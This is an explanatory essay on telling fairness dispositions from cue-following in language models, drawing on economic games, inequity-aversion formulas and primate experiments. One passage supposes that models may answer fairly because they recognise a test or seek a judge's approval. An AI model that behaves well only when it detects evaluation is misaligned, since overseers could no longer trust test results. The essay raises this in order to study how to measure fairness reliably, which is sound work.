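# Telling fairness dispositions from surface behavior in language models

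## What fairness tests measure, and why one answer can have several causes

In a fairness test, a language model divides something between two or more parties, or judges people, and a researcher compares the result with a standard of fair treatment. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are programs that produce text piece by piece from patterns in a very large body of writing. Many of the tests come from experimental economics, where researchers have watched people split small sums of money since the early 1980s. The tests matter because people have begun to let these models make decisions and want to know whether a model that looks fair in a test will also be fair in other situations.

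*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) contains a typical prompt. The model must decide how to divide $100 between itself and another player, and it may answer only with a whole number, the amount for the other player. Suppose the answer is 50. Such answers are common. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) gave a similar task to eight models from eight companies, and most models' answers centered on an even split, whatever the amount or the unit.

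Several different causes can lead a model to answer 50. It may care about the division itself, picking 50 because the two players then get the same, in which case it would also divide rice or working hours equally. It may recognize the task, which is one of the most famous experiments in social science, and recall the answer that usually counts as fair. The answer may also come from a word in the prompt, or from a role the prompt assigns, such as that of a helpful assistant. Or the model may be giving whatever answer a judge would approve of, which may have nothing to do with the other player. Einwiller and colleagues call the possible explanations numerous and hard to isolate, and do not choose among them. They mention biases from training, a lack of self-interest in the models, and over-reliance on fairness as a safe answer.

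The less flattering causes are worth taking seriously, because in two studies changing only the words around a game changed the models' choices. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players earns more by defecting whatever the other does, yet both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the larger models it covers cooperated almost every time when the options were labeled Cooperate and Defect, but their play became noisy and mixed when the labels were Circle and Square. Gharagozlou (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, compared two stories around games with the same payoffs and found much more cooperation when the story was about sharing between friends than when it was about business. Neither study tested the division of a fixed sum, and the second used models that are now old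 (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2).

### How developers train and prompt a model

The developer first pretrains a neural network, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable parameters, by tuning those parameters until the network predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in text from the web, books and papers. Recall arises because this text includes descriptions of economic games, with results and commentary, so the pretrained network can continue a description of a game the way the literature does.

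Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers show it examples of good answers. They also have people or another program score the answers it produces, then make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. An even split is easy to approve of. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) describes equal division as the usual social norm for this task. In the study, 1,153 people in the UK rated every split of £10, made by either a human or a language model acting for a human. They judged the model's offers less appropriate overall, but the most common response was the same for both. So post-training could instill either a concern for how benefits are divided or just a habit of giving uncontroversial answers to anything that resembles a moral question, and both would lead the model to answer 50.

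The system prompt is text that a company or researcher puts before the user's message, often to give the model a role or a set of rules. Einwiller and colleagues tried eight system prompts, one of them empty. Short prompts that only told the model it was an assistant changed little for most models. A long prompt that the company DeepSeek had written for its own product made several models more generous. So when researchers report how much a model gives, their result describes the model combined with a particular system prompt.

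Chance can also affect the answer. At each step the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the software picks one. At a temperature of zero, it always picks the most likely token; at 1.0, it samples in proportion to the model's probabilities. A single answer of 50 may be only one of many the model could have given, so researchers repeat the question. Einwiller and colleagues wrote ten neutral wordings and ran each ten times at temperature 1.0, for up to 100 answers per condition. Repeating one wording shows how much the answer varies by chance, but researchers need different wordings to see whether it depends on the phrasing.

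### Three games and how people play them

The $100 task is a dictator game, in which one player decides how to split a sum with a second player, who has no say. A dictator who cared only about money would keep everything. Because the recipient cannot retaliate, economists read a gift as a sign of generosity, fairness or some other non-strategic concern. *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) pooled the results of many such experiments and found that people give away about 28% of the sum on average.

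A language model that gives half is well above that human average, but people vary widely around it. *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (Fehr and Schmidt, 1999) compares two earlier experiments. In one, roughly 20% of dictators gave nothing, 60% gave something less than half, and 20% gave half. In the other, the shares were about 40%, 20% and 40%. Almost nobody gave more than half. The rules of the game also affect how much people give. When Zhang and Ortmann reanalyzed Engel's data in 2014, they found that people give less if the dictator can also take money from the recipient.

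In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and both get nothing if the second player rejects the proposal. *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and Kuilen, 2004) pooled 75 results from 37 papers. Proposers offered 40% on average, and responders rejected 16% of offers, with fewer rejections as the offered share rose. By contrast, a responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, and a proposer who knew this would offer next to nothing.

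A selfish proposer who fears rejection also has a reason to be generous, so the 40% is not a purer sign of fairness than the 28%. Fehr and Schmidt calculated that, against a plausible mix of responders, even a completely selfish proposer should offer about a third. Rejections are more informative, because neither greed nor simple kindness toward the proposer can explain why a responder would give up an offer of 20 out of 100 to leave the proposer with nothing.

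Third-party punishment removes the responder's personal grievance. An uninvolved observer watches a dictator game and may pay to reduce the earnings of a dictator who divided the sum unfairly. Fehr and Fischbacher, in *Third-party punishment and social norms* (2004), gave the dictator 100 points, the recipient none and the observer 50. Each point the observer spent took 3 points from the dictator. Almost two-thirds of observers punished unfair divisions, and they punished more the further the gift fell below half. On average, observers spent 14 points to take 42 from a dictator who gave nothing. Because wording can affect tests on people too, the instructions used "deduction points" instead of "punish" to avoid suggesting an answer.

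### A formula for inequity aversion

Inequity aversion is an objection to an unequal division. It is disadvantageous when one gets less than the other and advantageous when one gets more. Fehr and Schmidt put both into one formula. If a player receives x and the other player receives y, the player's utility, a number that is higher for outcomes the player prefers, is

U = x − α·max(y − x, 0) − β·max(x − y, 0).

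The first term is the player's own money. The second subtracts α for every dollar by which the player is behind, and the third subtracts β for every dollar by which the player is ahead. Only one penalty can apply at a time. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is no larger than α, since people mostly mind being behind more than being ahead, and that β lies between 0 and 1. A β of 1 would describe someone willing to throw away a dollar to reduce their own lead, which they consider implausible. They set no upper limit on α. A player with α = 4 would give up a dollar to reduce a better-off opponent's money by $1.25.

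Suppose a responder in the ultimatum game is offered 20 out of 100. If the responder accepts, x = 20 and y = 80, so the responder is 60 behind and the utility is 20 − 60α. Rejecting gives both players nothing and a utility of 0. The responder therefore rejects when α exceeds 1/3. A responder with α = 1 would reject any offer below a third of the sum.

A dictator who gives g dollars out of 100, with g no more than 50, keeps 100 − g and is ahead by 100 − 2g, so the utility is 100 − g − β(100 − 2g). Each extra dollar given reduces the dictator's money by 1 and the lead by 2, which changes utility by 2β − 1. The dictator therefore gives half if β is above 1/2 and nothing if it is below. With β = 0.6, for example, keeping everything has a utility of 40 and an even split has a utility of 50.

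This all-or-half prediction is wrong for people, since 60% gave something in between. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge this and suggest making the penalty for being ahead nonlinear. Einwiller and colleagues, however, found that Grok, Gemini and Llama frequently gave away most of the money. To fit that, the formula needs an α below −1/2, meaning a liking for being worse off, which its assumptions rule out.

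Researchers can also run the formula backwards and work out which α and β would reproduce a set of choices, whether the chooser is a person or a model. The result is a compact description of the choices, and people easily mistake it for more. A dictator's 50 implies only that β is above 1/2, and even that much holds only if the formula is the right one. Niszczota and Antoniou use another, in which players lose utility by falling short of a social norm. Applied to the dictator game with a norm of 50, it gives

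U = 100 − g − γ(50 − g)²

for gifts up to 50, where γ is the strength of the wish to follow the norm. A dictator limited to whole dollars gives exactly 50 once γ exceeds 1. With γ = 0.05 the best gift is 40, so the in-between gifts that embarrass the first formula come out naturally here. The second dictator never compares the two players' earnings at all. If the norm were 30, this dictator would have no reason to give more than 30, whereas an inequity-averse dictator with β above 1/2 would still give 50. From one ordinary dictator game, nobody could tell them apart.

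Third-party punishment has the same ambiguity. In the three-player version of the formula, each comparison with another player counts half. A point of punishment cuts the dictator's lead over the observer by 2 and the observer's lead over the recipient by 1, so the formula predicts punishment when α + β/2 exceeds 1. This observer punishes because of how their own payoff compares with the other players' payoffs. Another observer might deduct the same points because they believe dictators ought to share.

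### Equal division and equal treatment

In a second family of fairness tests, a model judges people who differ only in group membership instead of playing a game. A researcher might write two job applications that are identical except that one has a man's name and the other a woman's, and check whether the model's judgment changes. Two test cases that differ in exactly one feature are called a minimal pair. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has the skill to find the best way to assign staff to tasks but produces unfair assignments because it lets gender or age influence who gets which responsibilities.

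Equal division concerns the shares within one answer, while equal treatment concerns whether similar cases get similar answers. In a dictator game, a player who keeps 90 out of 100 with every recipient treats recipients equally but divides the total very unequally. A player who gives men 50 and women 45 divides it almost equally each time but treats men and women differently. A good score on one kind of test is therefore weak evidence about the other.

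A model can also fail a test of equal treatment in either direction, by favoring women over men or men over women. In Romero-Alvarado and colleagues' model, a correct answer is likely when the strength of a tendency lies between a lower and an upper limit, and less likely outside those limits. Their simplest example is a system that should pick whichever pot holds more money but prefers red to blue. With $100 in the red pot and $101 in the blue one, a slight preference for red is enough to make the system choose wrongly, but with $200 in the blue pot, only a strong preference is. A test can therefore miss a real bias when the right answer is far better than the alternative, so researchers have to vary that difference to find out how strong the bias is.

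### Dispositions and cues

Asking which cause produced the 50 means asking what the model would have done if something had been different. Philosophers use the word "disposition" for a property that concerns what a thing would do under certain conditions. A glass on a shelf is fragile because it would break if something struck it. The philosopher David Lewis, in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), states the simple analysis that a thing has the disposition to respond in a certain way to a stimulus if it would respond that way on meeting the stimulus. He rejects this analysis because the stimulus itself might add or remove the disposition, an objection he credits to C. B. Martin. For example, a device could harden a fragile glass at the moment of the blow, and the glass would survive even though it had been fragile before.

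If signs of a test prompt a model to choose fairly, every test will show fair choices, but the model may not make them elsewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes dispositions with a plain name, such as "fragile", from those with an explicit trigger and response, such as the disposition to break in response to being struck. "Fair" is a plain name, so an evaluator has to replace it with triggers and responses specific enough to check.

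A fairness disposition is a stable tendency to choose according to how benefits are divided between parties, even when the wording, the setting or what the chooser gives up changes. Cue-following is giving a fair-looking response because of a feature that usually accompanies fairness, such as a word, a famous game or a sign of being tested. If an evaluator removes the cue but keeps the division the same, a model with a fairness disposition should make the same choice, while a model following the cue should change its choice. Real cases will often be mixed. People give less when the rules also let them take, but few would conclude that human fairness is fake. Stability therefore has to come in degrees, and an evaluator should state the range of conditions over which a claim of fairness holds.

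AI research uses a related term, propensity. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally defines capabilities as what a system can do and propensities as what it tends to do. The battery covers 28 propensities, including altruism and cooperativeness, but not fairness in dividing things. A more useful precedent comes from Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, who estimated propensities such as risk aversion from one set of questions and used them to predict behavior on tasks they had held back. Because they had prompted the models toward each tendency, the result shows that such a measurement can detect an induced tendency, but it is less direct evidence about the tendencies a model has by default. Still, we should require any claim about a disposition to predict behavior beyond the original test.

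A fairness disposition is a pattern in what something would do, so attributing one requires no view on consciousness, just as calling a glass fragile doesn't imply that it feels anything. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) makes a similar distinction for language models. It defends the everyday practice of ascribing beliefs and desires to them, provided one understands these states in undemanding terms, and advises more caution about conscious experience. The same definition works for animals. In a 2003 experiment, capuchin monkeys refused cucumber after seeing a partner get grapes. One can ask whether they were responding to the unequal rewards or just to the sight of grapes, and leave open what the refusal felt like.

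## Two readings of monkeys that refuse unequal pay

The capuchins in that experiment lived at Emory University's Yerkes primate center in Atlanta and had practiced a simple trade for at least two years. An experimenter gave a monkey a small granite rock, held out an open palm, and gave the monkey food when it returned the rock. In *Monkeys reject unequal pay*, the primatologists Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal (2003) used this trade to test whether a monkey's willingness to trade for cucumber depends on what another monkey receives.

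Researchers have argued ever since about why the monkeys stopped trading. One reading is disadvantageous inequity aversion, meaning that the monkeys compared their rewards with their partner's and objected to getting less. The rival reading, the disappointment hypothesis, is that an animal refuses poor food because it saw or expected better food, regardless of what a partner gets.

### The 2003 experiment

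A monkey and its partner sat in adjoining compartments separated by mesh. Brosnan traded with each in turn, starting with the partner, until both had had 25 chances. After each successful trade, she gave the monkey a grape or a small piece of cucumber from a transparent bowl that both monkeys could see. All the monkeys chose grapes over cucumber at least 90% of the time, but they readily worked for cucumber when nothing better was around. Males in preliminary tests traded just as willingly when rewards were unequal, and the published results cover only five adult females.

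Each female went through two sessions of each of four conditions. Duncan (2003), in *Yerkes study*, gives the share of trades they completed, and the rest are refusals:

| Condition | What happened next door | Trades refused |
|---|---|---|
| Equal pay | The partner traded for cucumber | 5% |
| Unequal pay | The partner traded for a grape | 40% |
| No effort | The partner got a grape without trading | 80% |
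| Empty cage | There was no partner, and Brosnan put a grape where the partner usually sat | 45% |

In a little under half of the refusals, the monkey did not hand back the rock. In the others, it traded but would not take or eat the cucumber. It often threw the rock or the food out of the chamber.

The empty-cage figure is hard to explain under the fairness reading, as the psychologist Clive Wynne pointed out in 2004. *Attending to the Outcome of Others* (Fletcher, 2008) recounts his argument. In Wynne's figures, which differ slightly from Duncan's, monkeys refused 43% of the time when a partner got the grape and 49% when nobody did. There is no inequity when nobody else gets anything, so the sight of the grape seemed to be enough to cause refusals.

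Brosnan and de Waal answer that refusals rose from the first 15 trials of a session to the last 10 when a partner was getting grapes, and fell when the grapes went into an empty cage. That would make sense if a monkey gradually stops minding a grape that nobody eats but increasingly minds one that a partner gets. With five monkeys, however, their original test could not have reached the usual threshold for statistical significance even if all five had changed in the same direction. *Brosnan and de Waal reply*, published alongside Wynne's criticism, reanalyzes the data by fitting a straight line to the refusals in each condition, and reports clearly different slopes (P < 0.001). The reported degrees of freedom match 75 data points, 25 trials in each of three conditions, so the new test apparently treated trials rather than monkeys as its units. If so, it is good evidence that these five females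 behaved differently across conditions, but weak evidence about other capuchins.

Besides changing the partner's pay, the empty-cage condition also left the subject alone, and the grapes piled up because removing them would have disturbed the monkey. Brosnan and de Waal did not test a lone monkey working for cucumber with no grapes in view, so nobody can tell how much of the 45% came from the grapes and how much from being alone.

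### Evidence for inequity aversion

The best evidence for social comparison in the 2003 data is the no-effort condition, in which the partner got a grape without trading for it. Subjects refused twice as often in this condition as under unequal pay, although they saw grapes and got cucumber in both. A monkey that was only disappointed about grapes would have no obvious reason to care how its partner got them. But in *Effects of Food Preferences on Token Exchange and Behavioural Responses to Inequality*, which also used a token trade with female capuchins, Fontenot and colleagues (2007) found no sign that excusing the partner from work affected how often the subject failed to trade.

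Van Wolkenten, Brosnan and de Waal (2007), in *Inequity responses of monkeys modified by effort*, repeated the original experiment with more monkeys and added controls for two simpler explanations. A monkey might hold out for better food because it can see some (greed) or because it has eaten better food before (frustration). They concluded that neither could account for the refusals. They also varied the work, and the monkeys traded least when the work was hard and the partner got the better food. A difference in effort alone had no effect, so effort seems to amplify a reaction to unequal food but not to cause one.

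Fletcher instead let seven male capuchins choose the division by pulling one of two drawers. Either drawer gave the puller one piece of food, but one also gave the partner one piece and the other gave the partner three. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, counting pieces, the equal drawer has a utility of 1 and the unequal one 1 − 2α, so any monkey with an α above zero should choose the equal drawer. The males chose it more often than chance when a partner was there, and at chance levels when the other side was empty. Since the puller's own food was the same in both cases, disappointment about food is a poor explanation. The effect was modest, though. Six of the seven males showed the expected tendency, but it was statistically significant for only one of them individually, and none had to give up food to choose the equal drawer.

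Results for chimpanzees were less consistent. In a 2005 study by Brosnan and colleagues, chimpanzees housed in pairs and those from a group formed within the previous eight years objected to getting worse food than their partner, but those from a group that had lived together for 30 years did not. The proposed explanation was that close companions tolerate inequality, as human friends do. To check this, Brosnan, Talbot and colleagues tested 16 chimpanzees from long-established groups at another site (*Mechanisms Underlying the Response to Inequitable Outcomes in Chimpanzees, Pan Troglodytes*, 2010). These chimpanzees did object, so years of living together cannot be the whole explanation.

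The 2010 experiment also had better controls. Full containers of grapes and carrots stood in the same place in every session, so the sight of grapes could not by itself produce a difference between conditions. The researchers compared a social expectation, based on what the partner received, with an individual one, which they created by showing an animal a grape before the trade and then violated by giving it carrot. Males reacted more when the partner received a better reward. Females reacted more when they were shown a grape and given carrot, as the disappointment hypothesis predicts. The experiment, with ten males and six females, therefore supports a different reading for each sex.

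### Why a task and a partner might matter

The chimpanzees in the 2010 study objected to unequal food when they had to work for it, but not when the experimenters handed it out for free. *To Each According to His Need?* (Price and Brosnan, 2012) describes a similar pattern in one capuchin colony, which reacted to unequal rewards in two studies with a task but not in a study without one. One possible reason is that free food resembles ordinary feeding, where shares are often unequal.

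A later review, Schweinfurth and Call's *Capuchins (Sapajus apella) and their aversion to inequity*, sorted the capuchin results by task. None of the five experiments with free food found inequity aversion, while four of the five in which monkeys pulled a bar or drawer did. Token trades, the original method, produced five positive results and five negative ones. So a task seems to be necessary, at least in capuchins, but clearly not sufficient. The results also cluster by laboratory. Yerkes and a center at Georgia State University reported positive results with tokens, while a center in Rome reported negative results in three tasks. The median sample was eight monkeys. Schweinfurth and Call think real differences in conditions explain part of the variation, and note that monkeys with access to food before or after the test were more likely to refuse than those on restricted food.

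Brosnan and de Waal (2014), in *Evolution of responses to (un)fairness*, propose that inequity aversion evolved along with cooperation between animals that are neither relatives nor mates. An animal that hunts or forms alliances with unrelated partners does badly if a partner keeps taking most of the proceeds. If it refuses an unequal share, it loses food now, but it may get a larger share next time or leave and find a better partner. An animal that depends on a mate or close kin has less to gain from refusing, because changing partners is hard or impossible.

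The species tested by 2014 fit this fairly well. Brosnan and de Waal count capuchins, chimpanzees, macaques, dogs and crows among those that object to getting less than a partner. Orangutans and squirrel monkeys, which cooperate less with non-relatives, did not object, and neither did marmosets, tamarins or owl monkeys, which raise young in pairs or family groups. Squirrel monkeys did react when their own food got worse, which suggests that a species can show ordinary disappointment without objecting to a partner's better reward.

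However, the fit depends on judgment calls. *Evolution of responses to (un)fairness* lists bonobos among the species that object, but its list of studies has only one supporting entry for them, marked "maybe". It counts tamarins as showing no inequity aversion, whereas *Social and Non-social Mechanisms of Inequity Aversion in Non-human Animals* cites a tamarin experiment as evidence that they do. *Do chimpanzees really care about equity*, a post from the International Cognition and Culture Institute, objects to the premise, arguing that cooperation has little or no place in the ecology of capuchins and chimpanzees. Brosnan and de Waal would disagree, since they cite group hunting in both. *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions* discusses a 2024 meta-analysis of 18 species that found no inequity aversion overall, which leaves less for the hypothesis to explain.

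### Objecting to less and objecting to more

Brosnan and de Waal distinguish first-order inequity aversion, which is objecting to getting less than a partner, from second-order inequity aversion, which is objecting to getting more. They think the two evolved at different times. They argue that the second is more demanding because the animal has to foresee that its partner will be annoyed and then hold back from food it could have. In their view, a complete sense of fairness needs both.

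Capuchins mostly fail this stricter standard. National Geographic's *Envious capuchin monkeys react badly to raw deals* reports de Waal's observation that they dislike getting less but don't react to getting more. The chimpanzees in the 2010 study, by contrast, refused more often when they were getting the better food. This result is probably the hardest to explain with the disappointment hypothesis, since an animal that is getting grapes has nothing to be disappointed about. There are still explanations other than fairness, though. The two chimpanzees shared a den, so the one getting better food may have had reason to worry about the other.

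Brosnan and de Waal also rely on an ultimatum game for chimpanzees. The proposer chose between a token for an equal split and a token that favored itself, and the partner had to pass the token on before either got food. Proposers chose the equal split more often when they needed the partner. But, as in the human game, a selfish proposer who expected a refusal would also choose the equal split, and no partner actually refused an offer. In an earlier ultimatum game, chimpanzees shared as little as possible. Brosnan and de Waal conclude that fairness evolved for the benefits of continued cooperation and not for its own sake.

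Price and Brosnan are more cautious and avoid the word "fairness" for animals. To them, it implies an interest in equity that stays roughly constant across contexts and applies to others' outcomes about as much as one's own, and nobody had tested for that. A fairness disposition in language models means something similar. By this standard, even a well-supported finding that capuchins reject unequal pay would show only that they react to getting less.

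### Disappointment at food in view

The simplest version of the disappointment hypothesis is that seeing better food makes an animal expect it. Dubreuil, Gentile and Visalberghi (2006), in *Are capuchin monkeys (Cebus apella) inequity averse?*, put a preferred and a less preferred food on a tray and let a capuchin take only the less preferred one. Capuchins refused more often than they did with a tray of two less preferred pieces, both when the experimenters hid the better food and when they let it pile up in sight but out of reach. When a partner got the better food and ate it, the subject behaved as if there had been no better food, whereas inequity aversion predicts more refusals in that case. Dubreuil and colleagues suggest that the monkeys were frustrated at not getting food they could see, and that watching a partner eat made them more willing to eat.

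Bräuer, Call and Tomasello reported a similar result for all the great apes in 2006. According to Fletcher, their apes ignored fewer pieces of the worse food and stayed longer when another ape was getting the better food.

Both experiments gave food away without a task, and Brosnan and de Waal's side has relied heavily on this objection. The objection is fair, because free food has never produced the effect in capuchins. Company at meals could also hide inequity aversion by encouraging the subject to eat. But the objection does not apply to Bräuer, Call and Tomasello's 2009 study, in which apes traded tokens and again showed no clear inequity aversion, apart from the "maybe" for bonobos. Brosnan and colleagues responded to this by noting that the apes in both of Bräuer's studies sat about a meter apart in separate enclosures, while the chimpanzees in the 2005 study shared one. Schweinfurth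 and Call agree that most positive capuchin results come from animals sitting side by side, but they also count three experiments that found inequity aversion in monkeys facing each other.

Even if animals refuse unequal rewards only when they have to do a task, that alone does not favor social comparison, because an animal that has just worked may expect more from the person with the grapes than an animal waiting for a handout does. A test that could separate the readings would have an animal work while better food is in view and no partner gets any. Brosnan and de Waal's 2014 review argues that primates reliably keep working in that situation, citing the 2007 capuchin and 2010 chimpanzee studies. It also cites the 2003 experiment as evidence that monkeys mostly ignored better food that was merely visible, which is hard to reconcile with 45% refusals in front of an empty cage.

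### Frustration after eating better food

Another version attributes the refusal to what the animal itself received earlier. Psychologists have known for nearly a century that many mammals work or eat less after an unexpected drop in the quality of their food, an effect called successive negative contrast. In the 2003 study, the monkeys took turns as subject and partner. As McGetrick and Range explain in *Inequity aversion in dogs*, Roma and colleagues objected in 2006 that a monkey that started as the partner had been eating grapes, so cucumber was a step down for her whatever her neighbor was getting.

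Roma and colleagues tested this by fixing the roles. Four female capuchins, called models, got grapes in some phases and cucumber in others. Another four, called witnesses, got only cucumber. Witnesses seldom rejected cucumber, and did so no more often when the model was getting grapes. The models, who had eaten grapes, rejected cucumber more often than the witnesses.

Brosnan and de Waal (2006), in *Partial Support From a Nonreplication*, replied that Roma and colleagues had given the monkeys no task and had compared unlike measures. The 45% that Roma and colleagues quoted from the 2003 study combined refusals to trade with refusals of food. Refusals of food alone came to 25%, not far from the witnesses' rate of about 15%. Brosnan and de Waal also objected that nobody had directly tested the difference between the 15% for inequity and the roughly 20% for frustration. But the witnesses refused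 just as often when the model got cucumber, so the 15% is hard to explain as a response to inequity.

Their better argument is a second reanalysis of the 2003 data. Three of the five females had watched a partner get grapes before receiving any themselves in the experiment, and the other two had already had grapes as partners. Both groups refused about equally often in their first session, and the three refused no more in their second session, after they had eaten grapes too. This is the right comparison for testing the frustration account, and the result counts against it, but Brosnan and de Waal considered statistics meaningless with groups of three and two.

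In 2009, Silberberg and colleagues repeated Roma's design with tokens, which addressed the complaint that the original had no task. They used pine nuts as the better food and sunflower seeds as the worse. The monkeys almost never refused the seeds, whether a partner was getting pine nuts or they had eaten pine nuts themselves. Brosnan and colleagues acknowledge the study as an exception to the rule that tasks produce inequity aversion. The result doesn't support the frustration explanation either. The seeds may have been too good to refuse, in which case the experiment could not have detected either effect.

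### Protest at the person handing out food

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich objected that refusing an offer in the ultimatum game removes the inequality, but a capuchin that refuses cucumber increases it, because the partner keeps the grape. Suppose the cucumber is worth c, the grape is worth g, and α measures how much the monkey dislikes being behind. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, accepting the cucumber has a utility of c − α(g − c), and refusing it has −αg. Accepting is better by c(1 + α), so the more a monkey dislikes being behind, the more reason it has to keep the cucumber.

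Brosnan and de Waal replied in 2004 that their monkeys had no way to change the division. They were testing whether capuchins react when another animal gets more, which they saw as a precursor of the human response. Their 2014 review adds that people behave similarly in the impunity game, where a responder who refuses gets nothing while the proposer keeps the money. People still refuse about half as often as in the ultimatum game. The formula therefore doesn't explain these human refusals either, and people must have some motive other than reducing the inequality.

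A monkey that refuses cucumber may be disappointed in the experimenter. In this version of the disappointment hypothesis, called social disappointment, the animal protests against a person who could have treated it better. An experimenter with a bowl of grapes who hands over cucumber could have given a grape whether or not there is a partner, so social disappointment explains why monkeys also refuse in front of an empty cage. It also makes some sense of why they throw the food back, and why they refuse even though the partner keeps its grape. *Social disappointment and partner presence affect long-tailed macaque refusal behaviour* examines this account in macaques. About a decade after the first experiment, Price, in a thesis supervised by Brosnan, still described the experimenter's influence on inequity responses as unexplored.

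Pulling tasks give a partial answer. The experimenter only sets up the apparatus and the monkeys deal with each other, so Fletcher's males had no stingy person to protest against. But they were choosing a division rather than refusing one. To test refusals, researchers later replaced the person with a machine.

### What each hypothesis predicts

The table below assumes that the animal has to work for cucumber, and gives refusals relative to a session with no better food in sight. On the frustration account, refusals depend on the animal's own history, so the partner, the view and the distributor make no difference. In the 2003 experiment, a person always handed out the food, and only inequity aversion predicted more refusals under unequal pay than in front of the empty cage. The monkeys refused 40% of the time under unequal pay and 45% of the time in front of the empty cage.

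| Partner | Better food | Who distributes | Inequity aversion | Disappointment at food in view | Frustration after eating better food | Social disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Partner gets it (unequal pay, 2003) | Person | More | More | More only if the animal ate it earlier | More |
| Present | Partner gets it | Machine | More | More | More only if the animal ate it earlier | No change |
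| Present | In view, nobody gets it | Person | No change | More | More only if the animal ate it earlier | More |
| Present | In view, nobody gets it | Machine | No change | More | More only if the animal ate it earlier | No change |
| Absent | In view, nobody gets it (empty cage, 2003) | Person | No change | More | More only if the animal ate it earlier | More |
| Absent | In view, nobody gets it | Machine | No change | More | More only if the animal ate it earlier | No change |
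| Present or absent | None | Person or machine | No change | No change | More only if the animal ate it earlier | No change |

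## What the control experiments on apes and monkeys found

If a machine hands out the food, an animal that compares itself with its partner should still object to getting less, but an animal that objects out of disappointment in a person should have no reason to. Engelmann, Clift and colleagues (2017), in *Social disappointment explains chimpanzees' behaviour in the inequity aversion task*, tested this with nine chimpanzees at Leipzig Zoo. They varied whether the food came from a person or a machine, and whether the compartment next door held a partner or was empty. Testing all four combinations lets researchers estimate the effect of each feature separately and detect an interaction, where the effect of one feature depends on the other.

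### Chimpanzees

At the start of each trial, a chimpanzee could see a piece of preferred food and a piece of less preferred food on two platforms. It pulled a tool out of a slot, and the distributor then moved one piece to a table behind a window and the other into a trap. To get the food on the table, the chimpanzee had to push the tool into a second hole. The partner's side always went first and got the preferred food, even when no partner was there, and the subject always got the less preferred food. In the machine conditions, the experimenter stayed outside the room and the platforms tipped automatically or at the pull of a rope. A trial counted as a refusal if the chimpanzee took the tool, and so had seen which food it would get, but did not use the tool within 30 seconds.

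The chimpanzees refused in 26.1% of trials when a person distributed the food and in 2.4% when a machine did. With a person, they refused more often when the next compartment was empty than when a partner was eating there. With the machine, the partner made no detectable difference. Inequity aversion predicts more refusals when a partner is eating, and the same effect whether a person or a machine distributes the food. The results also don't fit the two explanations based on food, which are disappointment at food in view and frustration after eating better food. Both predict equal refusals in all conditions, because both foods were always visible and all the chimpanzees had eaten the preferred food in training just before the test.

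The case for social disappointment is less complete. Each chimpanzee met only one kind of distributor, so the comparison is between different animals, and at least one of the two groups had four members or fewer. The machine conditions also removed the person from the room, so the design can't separate the effect of being given poor food by a person from the effect of having a person present. The chimpanzees may also have been trying to get better food from someone they might influence. Engelmann and colleagues doubt this because the animals almost never begged, and they threw the tool out of the room in under 2% of trials. Mostly they dropped the tool or took it to a corner, though quietly refusing to cooperate can also be a way of bargaining.

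The chimpanzees could also push the tool into a second apparatus, which a different experimenter had stocked with the same less preferred food. This let them reject the distributor's offer and still eat. They did this about as often when the distributor was a person as when it was a machine. This result fits none of the accounts well. An animal protesting against a person might be expected to protest this way at least as readily as by going without food.

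### Long-tailed macaques

*Social disappointment and partner presence affect long-tailed macaque refusal behaviour* used the same design with 12 monkeys, seven with a person and five with a machine. A monkey pulled a lever, and a small conveyor belt brought it a piece of food. With a person, the median monkey refused 16.7% of the food in a session when a partner was present and 25% when the next compartment was empty. With the machine, the medians were 0% and 4.2%. In a statistical model that leaves out the interaction, the odds of refusing were about 13 times as high with a person as with the machine (p = 0.003), while the partner's presence had no clear effect.

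These researchers added a condition that the chimpanzee study lacked, in which the partner got the same poor food as the subject. The better food stayed in view, and the person could still have handed it over, so social disappointment predicts that monkeys would refuse more often with a person than with the machine. The ten monkeys still available rarely refused with either. This fits inequity aversion, since the partner was getting nothing better. The researchers suggest another explanation, that the monkeys had no reason to expect the better food. In earlier sessions the person had reached into its container for the partner's side, but in these sessions the person never did. The researchers conclude that more than one factor was at work.

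In the equal-reward sessions, the monkeys rarely refused even though a person was in the room, so a person's presence alone does not seem to put macaques off their food. This evidence is not conclusive, because these sessions always came last and the monkeys may have become used to poor food by then.

Like free food, a partner's presence may hide inequity aversion in this design, since the monkeys pulled the lever faster with a partner there (a median of 2.3 seconds) than without one (3.4 seconds). Keeping the partner there and changing only what it gets avoids this problem. In the machine group, with a partner present, the median refusal rate was zero when the partner got better food, and refusals were also very low when it got the same food. This is probably the cleanest comparison in the experiment, and it shows no sign of inequity aversion, although it is based on only five monkeys.

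With groups this small, even the order of sessions affects the results. Monkeys whose first sessions included a partner refused a median of 16.7% of the food, and those that began next to an empty compartment refused none. In the statistical model, this effect was nearly as large as the effect of the distributor.

### Bonobos

*Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions* (2025) reports a different pattern in six bonobos at Leipzig Zoo, tested with the chimpanzee procedure. They refused most when the machine distributed the food and a partner got the better piece. The estimated odds of refusing were about 19 times as high as with the machine and an empty compartment, though the standard error allows for anything from about 4 to 100 times. Inequity aversion can explain this result, but social disappointment cannot.

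But inequity aversion also predicts many refusals when a person hands out the food and a partner benefits, and the bonobos refused least in that condition. The researchers say they have no plausible explanation, but speculate that bonobos may be more docile toward a person's decisions. They propose a test in which a person prepares the food but leaves before the animal receives it.

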